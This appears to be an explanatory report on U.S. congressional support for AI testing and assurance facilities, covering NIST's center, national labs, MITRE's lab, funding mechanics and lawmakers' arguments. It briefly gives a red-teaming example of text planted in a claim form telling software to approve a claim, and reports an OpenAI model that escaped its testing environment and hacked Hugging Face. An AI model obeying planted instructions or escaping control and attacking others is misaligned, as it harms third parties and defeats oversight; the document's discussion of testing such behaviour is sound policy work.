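# Legislative support for AI testing and assurance facilities in the United States

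## What an AI testing facility is and how Congress can support one

An AI testing facility is a building, or sometimes only a set of computers, where specialists run AI systems under controlled conditions to learn what the systems can do and how they fail. The facilities that concern Congress belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency; the Energy Department's national laboratories; and nonprofit organizations that do research for the government under contract. Members of both parties have backed these facilities with bills, budget lines and public praise, which differ greatly in what they deliver.

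### Testing a system that sorts benefit claims

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants to buy a system that reads new claims and sorts them into those to pay at once and those for a caseworker to examine. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The agency takes 5,000 old claims that experienced caseworkers have already decided, removes the decisions, and has the system sort the claims. It then compares the results with the caseworkers' decisions. Running a system under set conditions and measuring how it does is called testing and evaluation.

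If the system agrees with the caseworkers on 95 percent of the 5,000 claims, it still makes 250 errors. The agency needs to know how many of those errors would pay someone who does not qualify and how many would leave a sick claimant in a queue, because the consequences differ. It also needs results for rare kinds of claim. If only 50 of the claims are handwritten and the system sorts all 50 correctly, its true error rate on handwritten claims could still be as high as about 6 percent. (After n trials without an error, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.) Narrowing that range takes more handwritten claims, which someone must first find and decide correctly.

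Old claims mostly show how the system handles honest input, so testers also use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. A tester might type a line into the free-text box telling the software to approve the claim, or upload a forged doctor's letter, and then record what gets through so that the developer can fix it. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, with "adversarial methods to find flaws and vulnerabilities".

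Testing also needs to cover how caseworkers use the system. If they come to trust its results, they may stop checking them, and testing the software alone won't reveal that. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, therefore includes "human-in-the-loop testing" among the subjects on which NIST would help develop voluntary standards. This means testing the system together with the people who use it.

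The agency wants assurance, which is evidence that justifies confidence that the system will work acceptably in its intended use. This evidence comes from these tests and from other checks, such as a review of the developer's records. Whether it is sufficient depends on the intended use as much as on the scores. The same results might justify letting the system choose which claims a caseworker reads first but fall well short of justifying automatic payment.

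A testbed is the equipment that lets the agency, or somebody who doubts the agency, repeat tests under the same conditions. The U.S. Senate bill's definition covers any "facility or mechanism, virtual or otherwise" equipped for rigorous, transparent and replicable tests, so software can count. In 2022, NIST was promoting one such testbed, Dioptra, as a way for researchers to try out attacks on machine-learning systems, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022). The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a comparable cybersecurity testbed, CyberNET, where mistakes don't harm anyone's actual network. The laboratory describes it as an isolated environment where researchers can repeat experiments on something resembling a company's network.

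### What a facility consists of

A testing facility first needs staff who understand both machine learning and the relevant subject, such as benefits law or virology. These people are expensive and industry wants them, so both bills address hiring. NIST has a special authority to hire critical technical experts, which Lieu's bill would extend from five years to seven.

A testing facility also needs computing power, because evaluators may have to run a large model thousands of times to get a stable result. The Senate bill would require NIST and the Energy Department to work out how much computing their tests need and, where practicable, to design tests at high, medium and low intensity. A small company or a county benefits office might be able to afford the low-intensity tests.

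Test data has to be secret as well as good, because a high score may reflect memory if the model has already seen the questions and answers in training. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026, is one way to prevent this. As NIST describes the program, data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a meaningful task to perform on it, and model providers submit their models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data in a closed environment and scores them all with the same metrics, so developers can compare results without getting the data to train on. The first three tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participation is voluntary for both data providers and model providers.

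Some tests also need secure rooms. The benefit claims contain medical records, and a developer will not hand over an unreleased model to a laboratory that might leak it. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may involve classified information, which may be handled only by people with clearances and only on approved premises.

Finally, a testing facility needs access to the models themselves. The benefits agency can write access into its purchase contract, but a public testing center that isn't buying anything generally has to ask for it. The level of access matters because a tester with only the public version of a chatbot cannot easily tell what the model would do without its safety filters. Testers don't have to ask for access to open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. NIST's list of the federal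 center's publications includes evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

### Three kinds of host

NIST's job is measurement. It does not write regulations for AI companies and cannot fine them. Its best-known AI product, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance that Congress asked for in a 2020 law. Because NIST lacks regulatory power, companies can show it an unreleased model without showing it to a regulator, but they can also decline. NIST houses the federal AI testing center. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

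That center has had three names in three years. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish the US AI Safety Institute through NIST in the week President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates the announcement to 1 November 2023. The institute's first director was announced in February 2024, in the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, so the founding date of "late 2024" in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* is too late. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). On 29 September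 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By 8 November the Associated Press was using the center's present name, CAISSI, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The Energy Department's national laboratories have very large computers and long experience with classified work, both of which NIST mostly lacks. The department operates three of the world's fastest supercomputers, at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, and funds classified AI research, according to *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. The administration already plans to use these computers for the Genesis Mission, which would combine the laboratories' computers and data into one platform for AI-driven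 science, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). AI testing would presumably have to compete with that work for computer time.

Nonprofit research contractors work for agencies under agreements and sell no AI models of their own, which gives them some distance from the companies whose systems they test. The most relevant example is MITRE, which NIST picked in December 2025 to run two AI centers. MITRE announced that it will use its own AI Lab and Federal AI Sandbox for the work. The kinds of host therefore overlap, because an agency can pay for a center that a contractor runs on its own premises. A lawmaker who wants more testing can support either the agency or the contractor.

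### What lawmakers can do

One commerce secretary created the federal center and another renamed it, both without a vote of Congress. Members who want a say in such a facility have several tools, which vary widely in strength.

An authorization is a law that creates a program or sets the most that the government may spend on it, but provides no money. An appropriation is a law that provides money for a fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Under the Constitution, no agency may draw on the Treasury without an appropriation. Lieu's bill would require NIST's director to set up the center "subject to the availability of appropriations" and would authorize $10 million for it in fiscal 2027. Congress would still have to provide that money through a separate appropriation.

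Congress authorizes programs and funds them through separate committees. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee write authorizations for NIST, while the Appropriations Committee in each chamber writes the spending bills, normally twelve a year. The commerce, justice and science bill funds NIST, and the energy and water bill funds the national laboratories. A testbed that NIST and the Energy Department run together therefore depends on two spending bills as well as the law that created it.

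Appropriators can also direct how an agency spends its money. The fiscal 2026 act sets aside up to $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation; "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum. More detailed instructions usually go into the committee report, which explains the bill. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) printed its report on the fiscal 2027 bill in May. Instructions in these reports generally lack the force of law, but agencies mostly follow them because the same members will write next year's budget.

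Members of Congress can also direct money to a named recipient through an earmark, which the House calls "community project funding" and the Senate calls "congressionally directed spending". NIST distributes the money through a program described in its *Congressionally Identified Project Program (CIPP)* (2026). According to the consultancy Federal Budget IQ, the rules for the fiscal 2026 bill require that the recipient be a nonprofit, that its project have a clear connection to the agency's mission, and that the member's request name the recipient. For fiscal 2027, Representative Ed Case of Hawaii requested funding for an applied AI cybersecurity laboratory at Hawaii Pacific University, and the House Appropriations Committee included $772,700 for it. The university will receive the money only if the final act includes it.

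An earmark is the most direct way for Congress to fund equipment at a particular facility, but it is an unreliable source of money. Congress funded all of fiscal 2025 with a stopgap law, and that year's commerce and science accounts contained no earmarks, as Federal Budget IQ notes. An increase in earmarks also does not mean that NIST's own scientists have more to spend. In the fiscal 2026 budget, earmarks rose while the agency's research program lost about $13 million, according to a budget presentation by NIST (2026).

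Hearings take little effort and aren't binding, but they put officials' positions on the record. On 14 January 2026, a House Science subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, about the administration's AI plans. MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, used the hearing to announce a bill that would write the federal center into law. Kratsios agreed that doing so was an "important part of the larger AI agenda" and added that the center should concentrate on standards.

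Public endorsement, such as speeches, laboratory visits, press statements and letters to colleagues, is weaker still. In a spring 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group of House members urged the leaders of the Appropriations Committee to prioritize funding for NIST, including its AI work. The letter did not itself provide any money, but appropriators must choose among thousands of requests, and they do so partly by counting the members who support each one.

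### From discussion draft to law

Press coverage often calls any text with a title an "act", so the name doesn't show how far the text has advanced in Congress. A discussion draft is a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing it. It has no bill number, and no committee can vote on it. Obernolte's project reached this stage in June 2026, when he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act.

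Once a member introduces a bill, it receives a number and goes to a committee, where most bills stop. If the committee's chair takes a bill up, members debate and amend it in a session called a markup. In June 2026, for example, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina offered an amendment to H.R. 9334 under which NIST could pay universities and nonprofits to test AI systems "in realistic environments with actual users" (House Science Committee, 2026). Her amendment uses the word "may", so NIST would be allowed to make these awards but not required to. When a bill uses "shall", the agency must act, at least if it has the money.

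A committee that approves a bill reports it to the full chamber, whose leaders decide whether it gets a vote. The House and the Senate must then pass the same text, and the President must sign it or Congress must override a veto. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. In 2024, the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorized a center much like CAISI, but the bill expired when that Congress ended. The committee also approved the CREATE AI Act in 2024, which would make a shared national computing resource for researchers permanent. Its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025, and by January 2026 it had been in committee since the previous March. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

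Sponsors can avoid some of this by attaching their text to a bill that Congress is sure to pass. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NIST to develop its risk framework, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization.

Even after Congress authorizes a program by law, appropriators can give it less than the permitted amount, or nothing, without breaking any rule. They may have less money to divide than the authorizing committee assumed, or they may prefer to fund something else. Late appropriations can also hold up a new program. When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that continues the previous year's funding and normally bars agencies from starting new programs. A newly authorized testbed has no previous year's funding to continue. On 23 January 2026, President Trump signed the act that funds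 NIST for fiscal 2026, almost four months into that fiscal year.

A facility can also have funding without an authorization. The federal testing center has operated this way since the Biden administration, on what the Associated Press puts at $10 million a year. Obernolte told the January hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and that the work needed a long-term mission. If Congress wrote the center into law, a commerce secretary could not abolish it on their own. Appropriators would still decide whether it had enough staff and computers for testing.

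## The reasons lawmakers give for public support

Members who want Congress to create or fund a testing facility give most of their reasons for public support in press releases, which staff usually draft and which often repeat whole sentences from one Congress to the next. The releases are weak evidence of motive, since members also have local reasons that they mention only in passing, such as a national laboratory in their state. They are better evidence of which arguments members expect to persuade people, and changes in wording between two versions of a bill's release can be informative.

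Three bills account for most of the statements. The TEST AI Act, which senators introduced in October 2023 and again in May 2025, would have NIST and the Energy Department set up testbeds together. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 bill that Young and Cantwell reintroduced in February 2026, would write the federal testing center into law and create testbeds with the national laboratories. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved on 25 June 2026, would also write the center into law. None of the three has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

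### Five reasons for public testing

Some lawmakers want to protect the public from systems that make mistakes. In an October 2023 statement from Senator Jim Risch's office, *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2023), Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, warned that AI systems can "fall short by providing inaccurate or biased data". A biased system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, which a good average score can hide. *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2023), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, as saying that AI "must be tested thoroughly to ensure it is used responsibly". In the same statement, Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, gave a narrower aim, to "improve the trustworthiness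 of AI systems used by federal agencies", which would cover software that an agency buys to sort benefit claims but not software that a bank buys to sort loan applications.

Senator Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, supported the same bill mainly for national security reasons. He said in 2023 that AI "attracts malevolent actors who aim to exploit its capabilities". The bill provided for classified testbeds where necessary. In June 2026, Trahan made a broader case for the draft Great American AI Act. She said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that the threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" were growing by the day.

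A month later, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of one of its models, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source machine-learning tools. Obernolte told a House hearing the next day that the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Risch had worried about people misusing AI, but Obernolte's concern was a developer losing control of it. The two dangers need different tests. Specialists test for misuse by trying to get dangerous help out of a model, and for loss of control by giving the model tools and a task, then watching whether it stays within its permissions.

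Sponsors also argue that the government can't judge AI systems without its own experts and equipment. Senator Ben Ray Luján's office made this case most fully in *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, a one-page summary of the 2023 bill. The office wrote that the Energy Department was "the only agency" with enough computers and data for work on advanced systems, while NIST had experience in managing AI risks. It therefore presented a joint testbed as a way to combine what each agency had.

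At the January 2026 hearing, Obernolte also called the center's evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", MeriTalk reported. These regulators include the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration. Each will have to judge products that contain AI, and without a shared center each would need its own team of testers.

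This is probably the strongest of the five reasons, because an agency that can't run tests has to rely on the vendor's claims whether AI turns out to be very dangerous or merely unreliable. But a law can create a facility without ensuring that it has staff. Kratsios told the July hearing that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested that the center recruit them for limited "tours of duty".

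Other statements present testing as a way to get more people to use AI. Senator Dick Durbin and his cosponsors said in May 2025 that the TEST AI Act would "build trust and confidence for Americans utilizing AI systems", according to his office's *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025). In February 2026 Cantwell said that the center, the testbeds and a set of prize competitions would help "companies and consumers better use AI in a safe and secure manner". Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the bill "helps build trust and accelerate widespread AI adoption". The Senate Commerce Committee published both statements in *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*.

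The reasoning is plausible. A hospital that can't tell whether a diagnostic tool works may put off buying it, and a credible independent test would show whether it does. The test would also keep the hospital from buying a tool that doesn't work, so good testing should speed up the adoption of some systems and slow down others. In their statements, the sponsors mention only faster adoption and give no figures for how many buyers are holding back because they lack test results.

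The last reason is competition with other countries, above all China. Young said in February 2026 that he wanted "to maintain American leadership in the global race to advance AI". He didn't name China in that statement, but members do so freely in hearings. At a Senate hearing on 10 September 2025, Cantwell said she did not want China to profit from building data centers in the Middle East. She called for a "tech-NATO", in which the United States and its allies would agree on common technology standards. Blackburn said at the same hearing that she was concerned about the country "retaining the ability to set standards". The hearing transcript is the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026).

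Standards are the main link between testing facilities and this competition. If American laboratories work out how to measure an AI system's reliability, their methods may become the international standard, and American companies will already know how to meet it. More than 45 technology companies and advocacy groups made a similar argument in a July 2024 letter to the Senate, which the Senate Commerce Committee quoted in *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. They wrote that without the AI Safety Institute, the United States "risks ceding leadership to other countries", including allies, that were developing their own AI metrics and testbeds.

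The argument is weaker when it concerns the pace of AI development. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, noted in June 2026 that American AI companies had attracted about $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the world total. A testing center adds almost nothing to that sum. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin instead justified the center by its contribution to cybersecurity and to American leadership in research and evaluation.

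Members can vote for the same bill for different reasons. The official purpose of the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is "to ensure continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, described the center as an initiative "to measure risks of advanced AI systems". The committee approved the bill unanimously. Having several rationales helps a bill pass, but it leaves the center's priorities open. With a small staff, its director would have to choose between looking for dangerous capabilities and writing standards that help American exports, and could cite a sponsor in support of either.

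### How the reasons changed after 2023

Four of the TEST AI Act's five original sponsors reintroduced it, so their stated reasons can be compared fairly cleanly over time. In 2023 the sponsors said the bill would "drive innovation, protect national security, and safeguard Americans against risks". In May 2025, *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025), from Senator Jim Risch's office, gave the third aim as to "build trust in these technologies". Durbin's office kept the older phrase in its headline, so not all the sponsors had dropped it.

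Senators also issued statements on the Future of AI Innovation Act in both 2024 and 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee published the first set in *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*, and Senator Todd Young's office published the second in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The table compares what five of the senators said each time.

| Senator | First version | Second version |
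|---|---|---|
| Risch | 2023: "substantial threats to privacy and national security" | 2025: "potential threats to privacy and national security" |
| Durbin | 2023: "outline necessary oversight" | 2025: "establish necessary guardrails" |
| Luján | 2023: "inaccurate or biased data" | 2025: "inaccurate or biased data" |
| Young | 2024: innovation "while accounting for potential risks" | 2026: no mention of risks |
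| Cantwell | 2024: no mention of safe use | 2026: use of AI "in a safe and secure manner" |

Risch and Young toned down their warnings, while Luján kept his and Cantwell added one. Durbin's edit is hard to classify because "guardrails" is milder than "oversight" but "establish" is firmer than "outline". Young's office wrote that the new version of his bill reflected President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. At least some of the new language was therefore an adjustment to the administration in office, and it doesn't show that Young had come to think AI less risky.

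Lawmakers also cited competition more over time, and the change of president does not fully explain the increase. None of the five senators mentioned China or a race when they introduced the TEST AI Act in 2023. Young was already talking about a "global race" in April 2024, under President Biden. Blackburn had stressed trustworthy federal systems in 2023, but that April she said the new bill would ensure the government "helps, rather than hinders, technological advancement". The two bills differ in scope, which may explain part of her shift.

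Of the reasons lawmakers gave for public support, bias lost the most prominence. The 2025 TEST AI Act still listed it among the subjects for a working group on standards, but Cantwell, Young, Obernolte and Trahan left it out of their 2026 statements on their own bills. Meanwhile, some Republicans were using the word in another sense. At the September 2025 hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri said his staff had just asked ChatGPT a series of yes-or-no questions, and it had answered "no" to whether God is real and whether COVID was made in a lab. Schmitt called this "content bias" and asked Kratsios about disclosure requirements or audit standards. A testbed could measure how often a system wrongly rejects claims from one ethnic group, because caseworkers can establish which claims were valid. Measuring Schmitt's kind of bias would require agreement on the right answers to political and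 religious questions, which Congress is unlikely to reach.

Safety returned as a reason in the summer of 2026 with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced on 23 July that would require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its sponsors were concerned with catastrophes that a handful of models might cause, rather than the errors in medicine, finance and government that had concerned Luján in 2023. One sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who also cosponsored the Great American AI Act draft, had said in June that the country should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China". Seven weeks later, after the OpenAI incident, she complained that an AI system had broken out of "its own developer's testing environment". *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office,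 also quotes Trahan, who said that Americans "deserve confidence" in how companies develop the most powerful models.

The argument based on government expertise changed least. Luján used it to support the testbeds in 2023, and Obernolte used it to support the federal center in 2026, under a president of a different party.

### Test methods as a public good

Economists have a more general argument for public funding. Markets supply too little of public goods, which many people can use at once and which are hard to withhold from people who don't pay. This argument applies to only some of what a testing facility produces.

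When one laboratory uses a method for measuring how often a chatbot reveals private data, the method remains just as available to others. Once the inventor publishes it, competitors can use it without paying. The inventor could keep it secret and charge for it, but then outsiders couldn't check the results, and buyers couldn't compare them with results from other laboratories. A company developing such a method therefore faces the whole cost but can expect only part of the benefit. If its share is smaller than the cost, the company won't go ahead, even when the total benefit is much larger than the cost.

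Suppose the method costs $5 million to develop and is worth $0.5 million to each of 30 users, including hospitals, insurers and software companies. Any user that paid for it alone would lose $4.5 million, so none does. Yet the method is worth $15 million to all 30 users combined. If the government pays the $5 million and publishes the method, the country gains a net $10 million.

The 30 users could also split the cost. Each would pay about $167,000 and come out about $333,000 ahead. But a user who stays out while the others pay gets the full $500,000, so each has a reason to wait. Cooperation is still possible, since any 11 users could fund the method and come out ahead. It is easier for a few large companies that deal with each other regularly than for several hundred hospitals.

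Small changes to the numbers remove the case for public money. With only eight users, the method would be worth $4 million in total, so nobody, including the government, should pay $5 million for it. If the method were worth $6 million to one large developer, that developer would pay for it alone and the other users would benefit anyway. Officials don't know these values, so they have to ask the users, who have a strong incentive to exaggerate when somebody else is paying.

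Published test results fit the argument well, because every potential user of an open-weight model can read the federal center's evaluation of it. Reference data, meaning test questions with verified answers, fits less well, because publishing the questions can spoil them for later tests. NIST's hidden-data program avoids this by sharing the scores instead of the questions.

A confidential report mostly benefits the company that receives it, which learns about its faults before its customers do and can reasonably pay for the report. But some faults endanger people outside the company. If a confidential test leads a developer to remove a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, people who have never used the model are safer, and the developer can't charge them for that. Public money for confidential security tests can therefore make sense because the tests protect people from harm,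 not because they share knowledge.

The sponsors' statements on the testing bills don't set out this argument. Obernolte came closest in June 2026, when he described a different project, the National AI Research Resource, as "shared national research infrastructure". The resource would give researchers and students access to computing power and data. He warned that advanced research might otherwise take place only "behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Computing time isn't a public good in the strict sense, because two researchers can't use the same processor at full capacity at once. The official purpose of the U.S. Senate bill from Young and Cantwell includes ensuring that "companies of all sizes can succeed and thrive". Small companies have the most to gain from a free test method, because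 they couldn't have afforded to develop one.

### Objections to public funding

One could argue that AI developers should pay for the tests because they profit from their systems, much as drug companies pay for clinical trials. No lawmaker appears to have raised exactly this objection to the testing bills, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, came close on 31 July 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee considered several of them. "Private individuals develop this amazing product—all without the government's help", he said, and he mocked the idea that the industry now needed that help to succeed (Senate Commerce Committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*). Babin's investment figure strengthens the argument that developers should pay. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center, about one dollar for every $10,000 of venture capital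 that American AI companies received in 2025.

Developers can clearly afford it, but the invented example shows why they might still not pay for methods that their competitors would get free. Independence also matters, because a laboratory that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient with them. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the 2025 TEST AI Act, arguing that companies were deploying AI in high-stakes settings "without independent oversight or clear standards". These replies justify an independent source of money, which doesn't have to be general taxation. Congress could impose a fee on all large developers and give the proceeds to a public laboratory. This would address both problems, although a mandatory fee would fit poorly with a program that sponsors describe as voluntary.

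Public laboratories might also crowd out private testers. Private firms have to charge and would struggle to compete with a federal center that did the same work for free. This objection, too, seems to have no prominent advocate in the debate over these bills. The objection would be strongest if the center ran routine tests for individual companies, which private firms can do and which the public-good argument doesn't cover. If the center develops and publishes methods, private testers get free tools and a common standard for their reports. The Great American AI Act draft would have public and private laboratories collaborate in a testbed program, and the FRONTIER Act's audits would bring private evaluators more business. Competition for staff is less of a concern because, by Kratsios's account, the government struggles to hire testers.

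Cruz mainly objected that testing leads to regulation. He told the 2024 meeting that the committee was taking "the first steps following the Europeans to heavy-handed AI regulation". He objected most strongly to the Future of AI Innovation Act, which he said would write into law a "radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and people from large technology companies, MeriTalk reported. The TEST AI Act passed the committee the same day in a group of largely uncontroversial bills, so the institute drew much more opposition than the testbeds. Later that year, the sponsors failed to get the Future of AI Innovation Act into the annual defense bill amid resistance from Cruz and a few other Republicans, according to the Axios article *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*.

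Kratsios made a similar complaint at the September 2025 hearing, saying that the Biden administration had wanted a market with only a few model builders, which the government could "control through standard setting at NIST". He nonetheless supported writing the center into law four months later, after the Trump administration had renamed it and changed its emphasis. He seems to have objected to what the previous administration might do with a testing center rather than to testing itself.

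The usual reply to Cruz is that NIST can't regulate anyone and that the standards would be voluntary. This is true but doesn't fully answer him, because Obernolte has openly said that he wants regulators to use the center's evaluations. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further and require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for Energy Department testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Experienced government testers would make such a law easier to carry out, but they would also help a regulator see when a proposed rule was unnecessary or aimed at the wrong systems. Cruz told the 2024 meeting that cybersecurity weaknesses were probably a risk the country could guard against now, and finding them requires testing.

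He also feared regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In his account, large AI companies exaggerate the dangers, place former employees in government to write the rules, and end up protected from smaller competitors. The long list of technology companies and groups that endorsed the 2024 bill fits this account, but it fits equally well with companies wanting good test methods that they don't have to pay for. Publishing the test methods offers some protection against capture, because small companies can use and criticize them, whereas rules that officials and large companies work out in private are hard to challenge. Publication won't help much if only the largest companies can afford to run the tests.

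The remaining objection is that people may mistake a government test for government approval. No lawmaker or witness seems to have pressed this objection against these bills, but the lobbying around AI testing gives it some support. In July 2025 GovTech reported that technology lobbyists were urging the government to develop an AI testing protocol that would give companies a "government-backed certification process to build their legitimacy" while leaving them free to operate as they saw fit.

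A federal laboratory might find a system accurate enough to decide which benefit claims a caseworker reads first. The vendor could then advertise it as "federally tested" to an insurer that wants to reject claims automatically, a use the laboratory never examined. The laboratory can guard against this by stating which version it tested and for what use, reporting the error rates, and refusing to issue a general pass. Careful buyers will read those details, but many others will see only the advertisement. Sponsors who hope testing will speed up adoption rely on the public finding a federal test reassuring, so they have more reason than most to insist that the laboratory also publish its unfavorable results.

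## Endorsing a nonprofit laboratory: MITRE in Virginia

On 25 March 2024, Senator Mark Warner and Representatives Don Beyer and Gerry Connolly, all Virginia Democrats, helped open the AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, an AI testing laboratory at MITRE's headquarters in McLean. The three attended and praised the laboratory, but Congress had not created it, and none of them mentioned money in their published statements. The laboratory's later history gives some idea of how much such praise helps a testing facility.

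Warner, Connolly and Beyer each described the laboratory slightly differently. In the announcement from MITRE (2024), Warner spoke of "extracting maximum value from AI while mitigating some of its risks". He sounded more anxious in his speech. FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks* reports that he worried Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were racing so hard to build the best language model that they weren't building in assurance, and that he saw a need to "come up with the standards". Connolly wanted the government to embrace AI "safely and with the proper guardrails in place". Beyer also mentioned agencies' secure use of AI, but he was mostly pleased for Northern Virginia, which he saw continuing "to lead the way on tech innovation".

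Connolly's description fits best, because the laboratory mainly examines systems that an agency plans to use. It can do little about the race Warner described, since a developer too rushed to test its own model is unlikely to bring it to the laboratory in McLean. MITRE can't write binding standards, but it can advise the people who do. The Federal Aviation Administration and its industry partners had already consulted MITRE about an aircraft software standard that didn't cover machine learning.

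### How the laboratory tests a system

MITRE uses "AI assurance" to mean the whole process of finding, assessing and managing a system's risks, rather than the evidence that process produces. In slides from August 2024, MITRE (2024) divided the work into three services, which the invented system that sorts disability claims can illustrate.

In the first service, discovery, MITRE's staff would work with the agency to identify how the system might harm claimants or the agency itself, partly by looking at similar systems. In the second, evaluation, they would use the agency's data or synthetic claims to estimate how likely and how serious each harm is. The third, management, covers fixes and monitoring, and has to allow for model drift, the change in a system's performance as new claims come to differ from those in its training data. The agency receives an assurance plan, which it has to carry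 out itself. MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab* offers these services at any stage, from an idea to a system already in use.

MITRE can rearrange the laboratory to simulate a particular workplace. Two rooms have instruments for observing people as they work with an AI system, and testers can synchronize these instruments with a web-based "test harness" that takes measurements automatically. For the claims system, testers could insert 100 wrong recommendations into a batch and count how many the caseworkers accept. If the caseworkers accept 40 but would have got only 10 of those claims wrong on their own, the software has caused about 30 errors that a test of the software alone would have missed.

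The laboratory has its own guide for red-teaming and draws on ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of the methods attackers use against AI systems. The catalog includes real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. Testers also have a separate secure environment for large language models.

To check for bias, MITRE asks, among other things, whether a system works equally well for different groups. For privacy, it asks whether the system lets people control how their information is used. This is stricter than a security test, because the claims system could keep medical records safe from thieves and still fail if claimants had no say over what else the agency did with the records.

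The slides describe three completed cases. In the first, a company had built AI into a microscope to help pathologists find cancer. MITRE wrote software that gave the images flaws that occur in ordinary use, such as poor focus, uneven lighting and dark edges. The system then had trouble identifying potentially cancerous cells, and MITRE suggested that the company refine the product before clinical use. In the second, MITRE reviewed systems that check identity documents. It found that face matching worked less well for some demographic groups and that false documents could fool the software. It suggested checking documents against an online database where security matters most.

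The third case was a hospital robot that finds a patient's room and measures vital signs without touching the patient. MITRE listed 58 risks and prioritized two, measuring the wrong patient and getting lost. It reduced the first by adding wristband checks and asking for the patient's name and date of birth, and the second by adding more navigation software.

The microscope case is the most convincing, because MITRE tested the product against flaws that occur in ordinary use and reached a conclusion unfavorable to the company. With the robot, MITRE was examining its own work, since it had bought the machine and written its software. Checking one's own work is good engineering practice, but a buyer would not accept it as independent assurance from any other vendor. The slides also contain no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how badly the microscope or the document checks performed.

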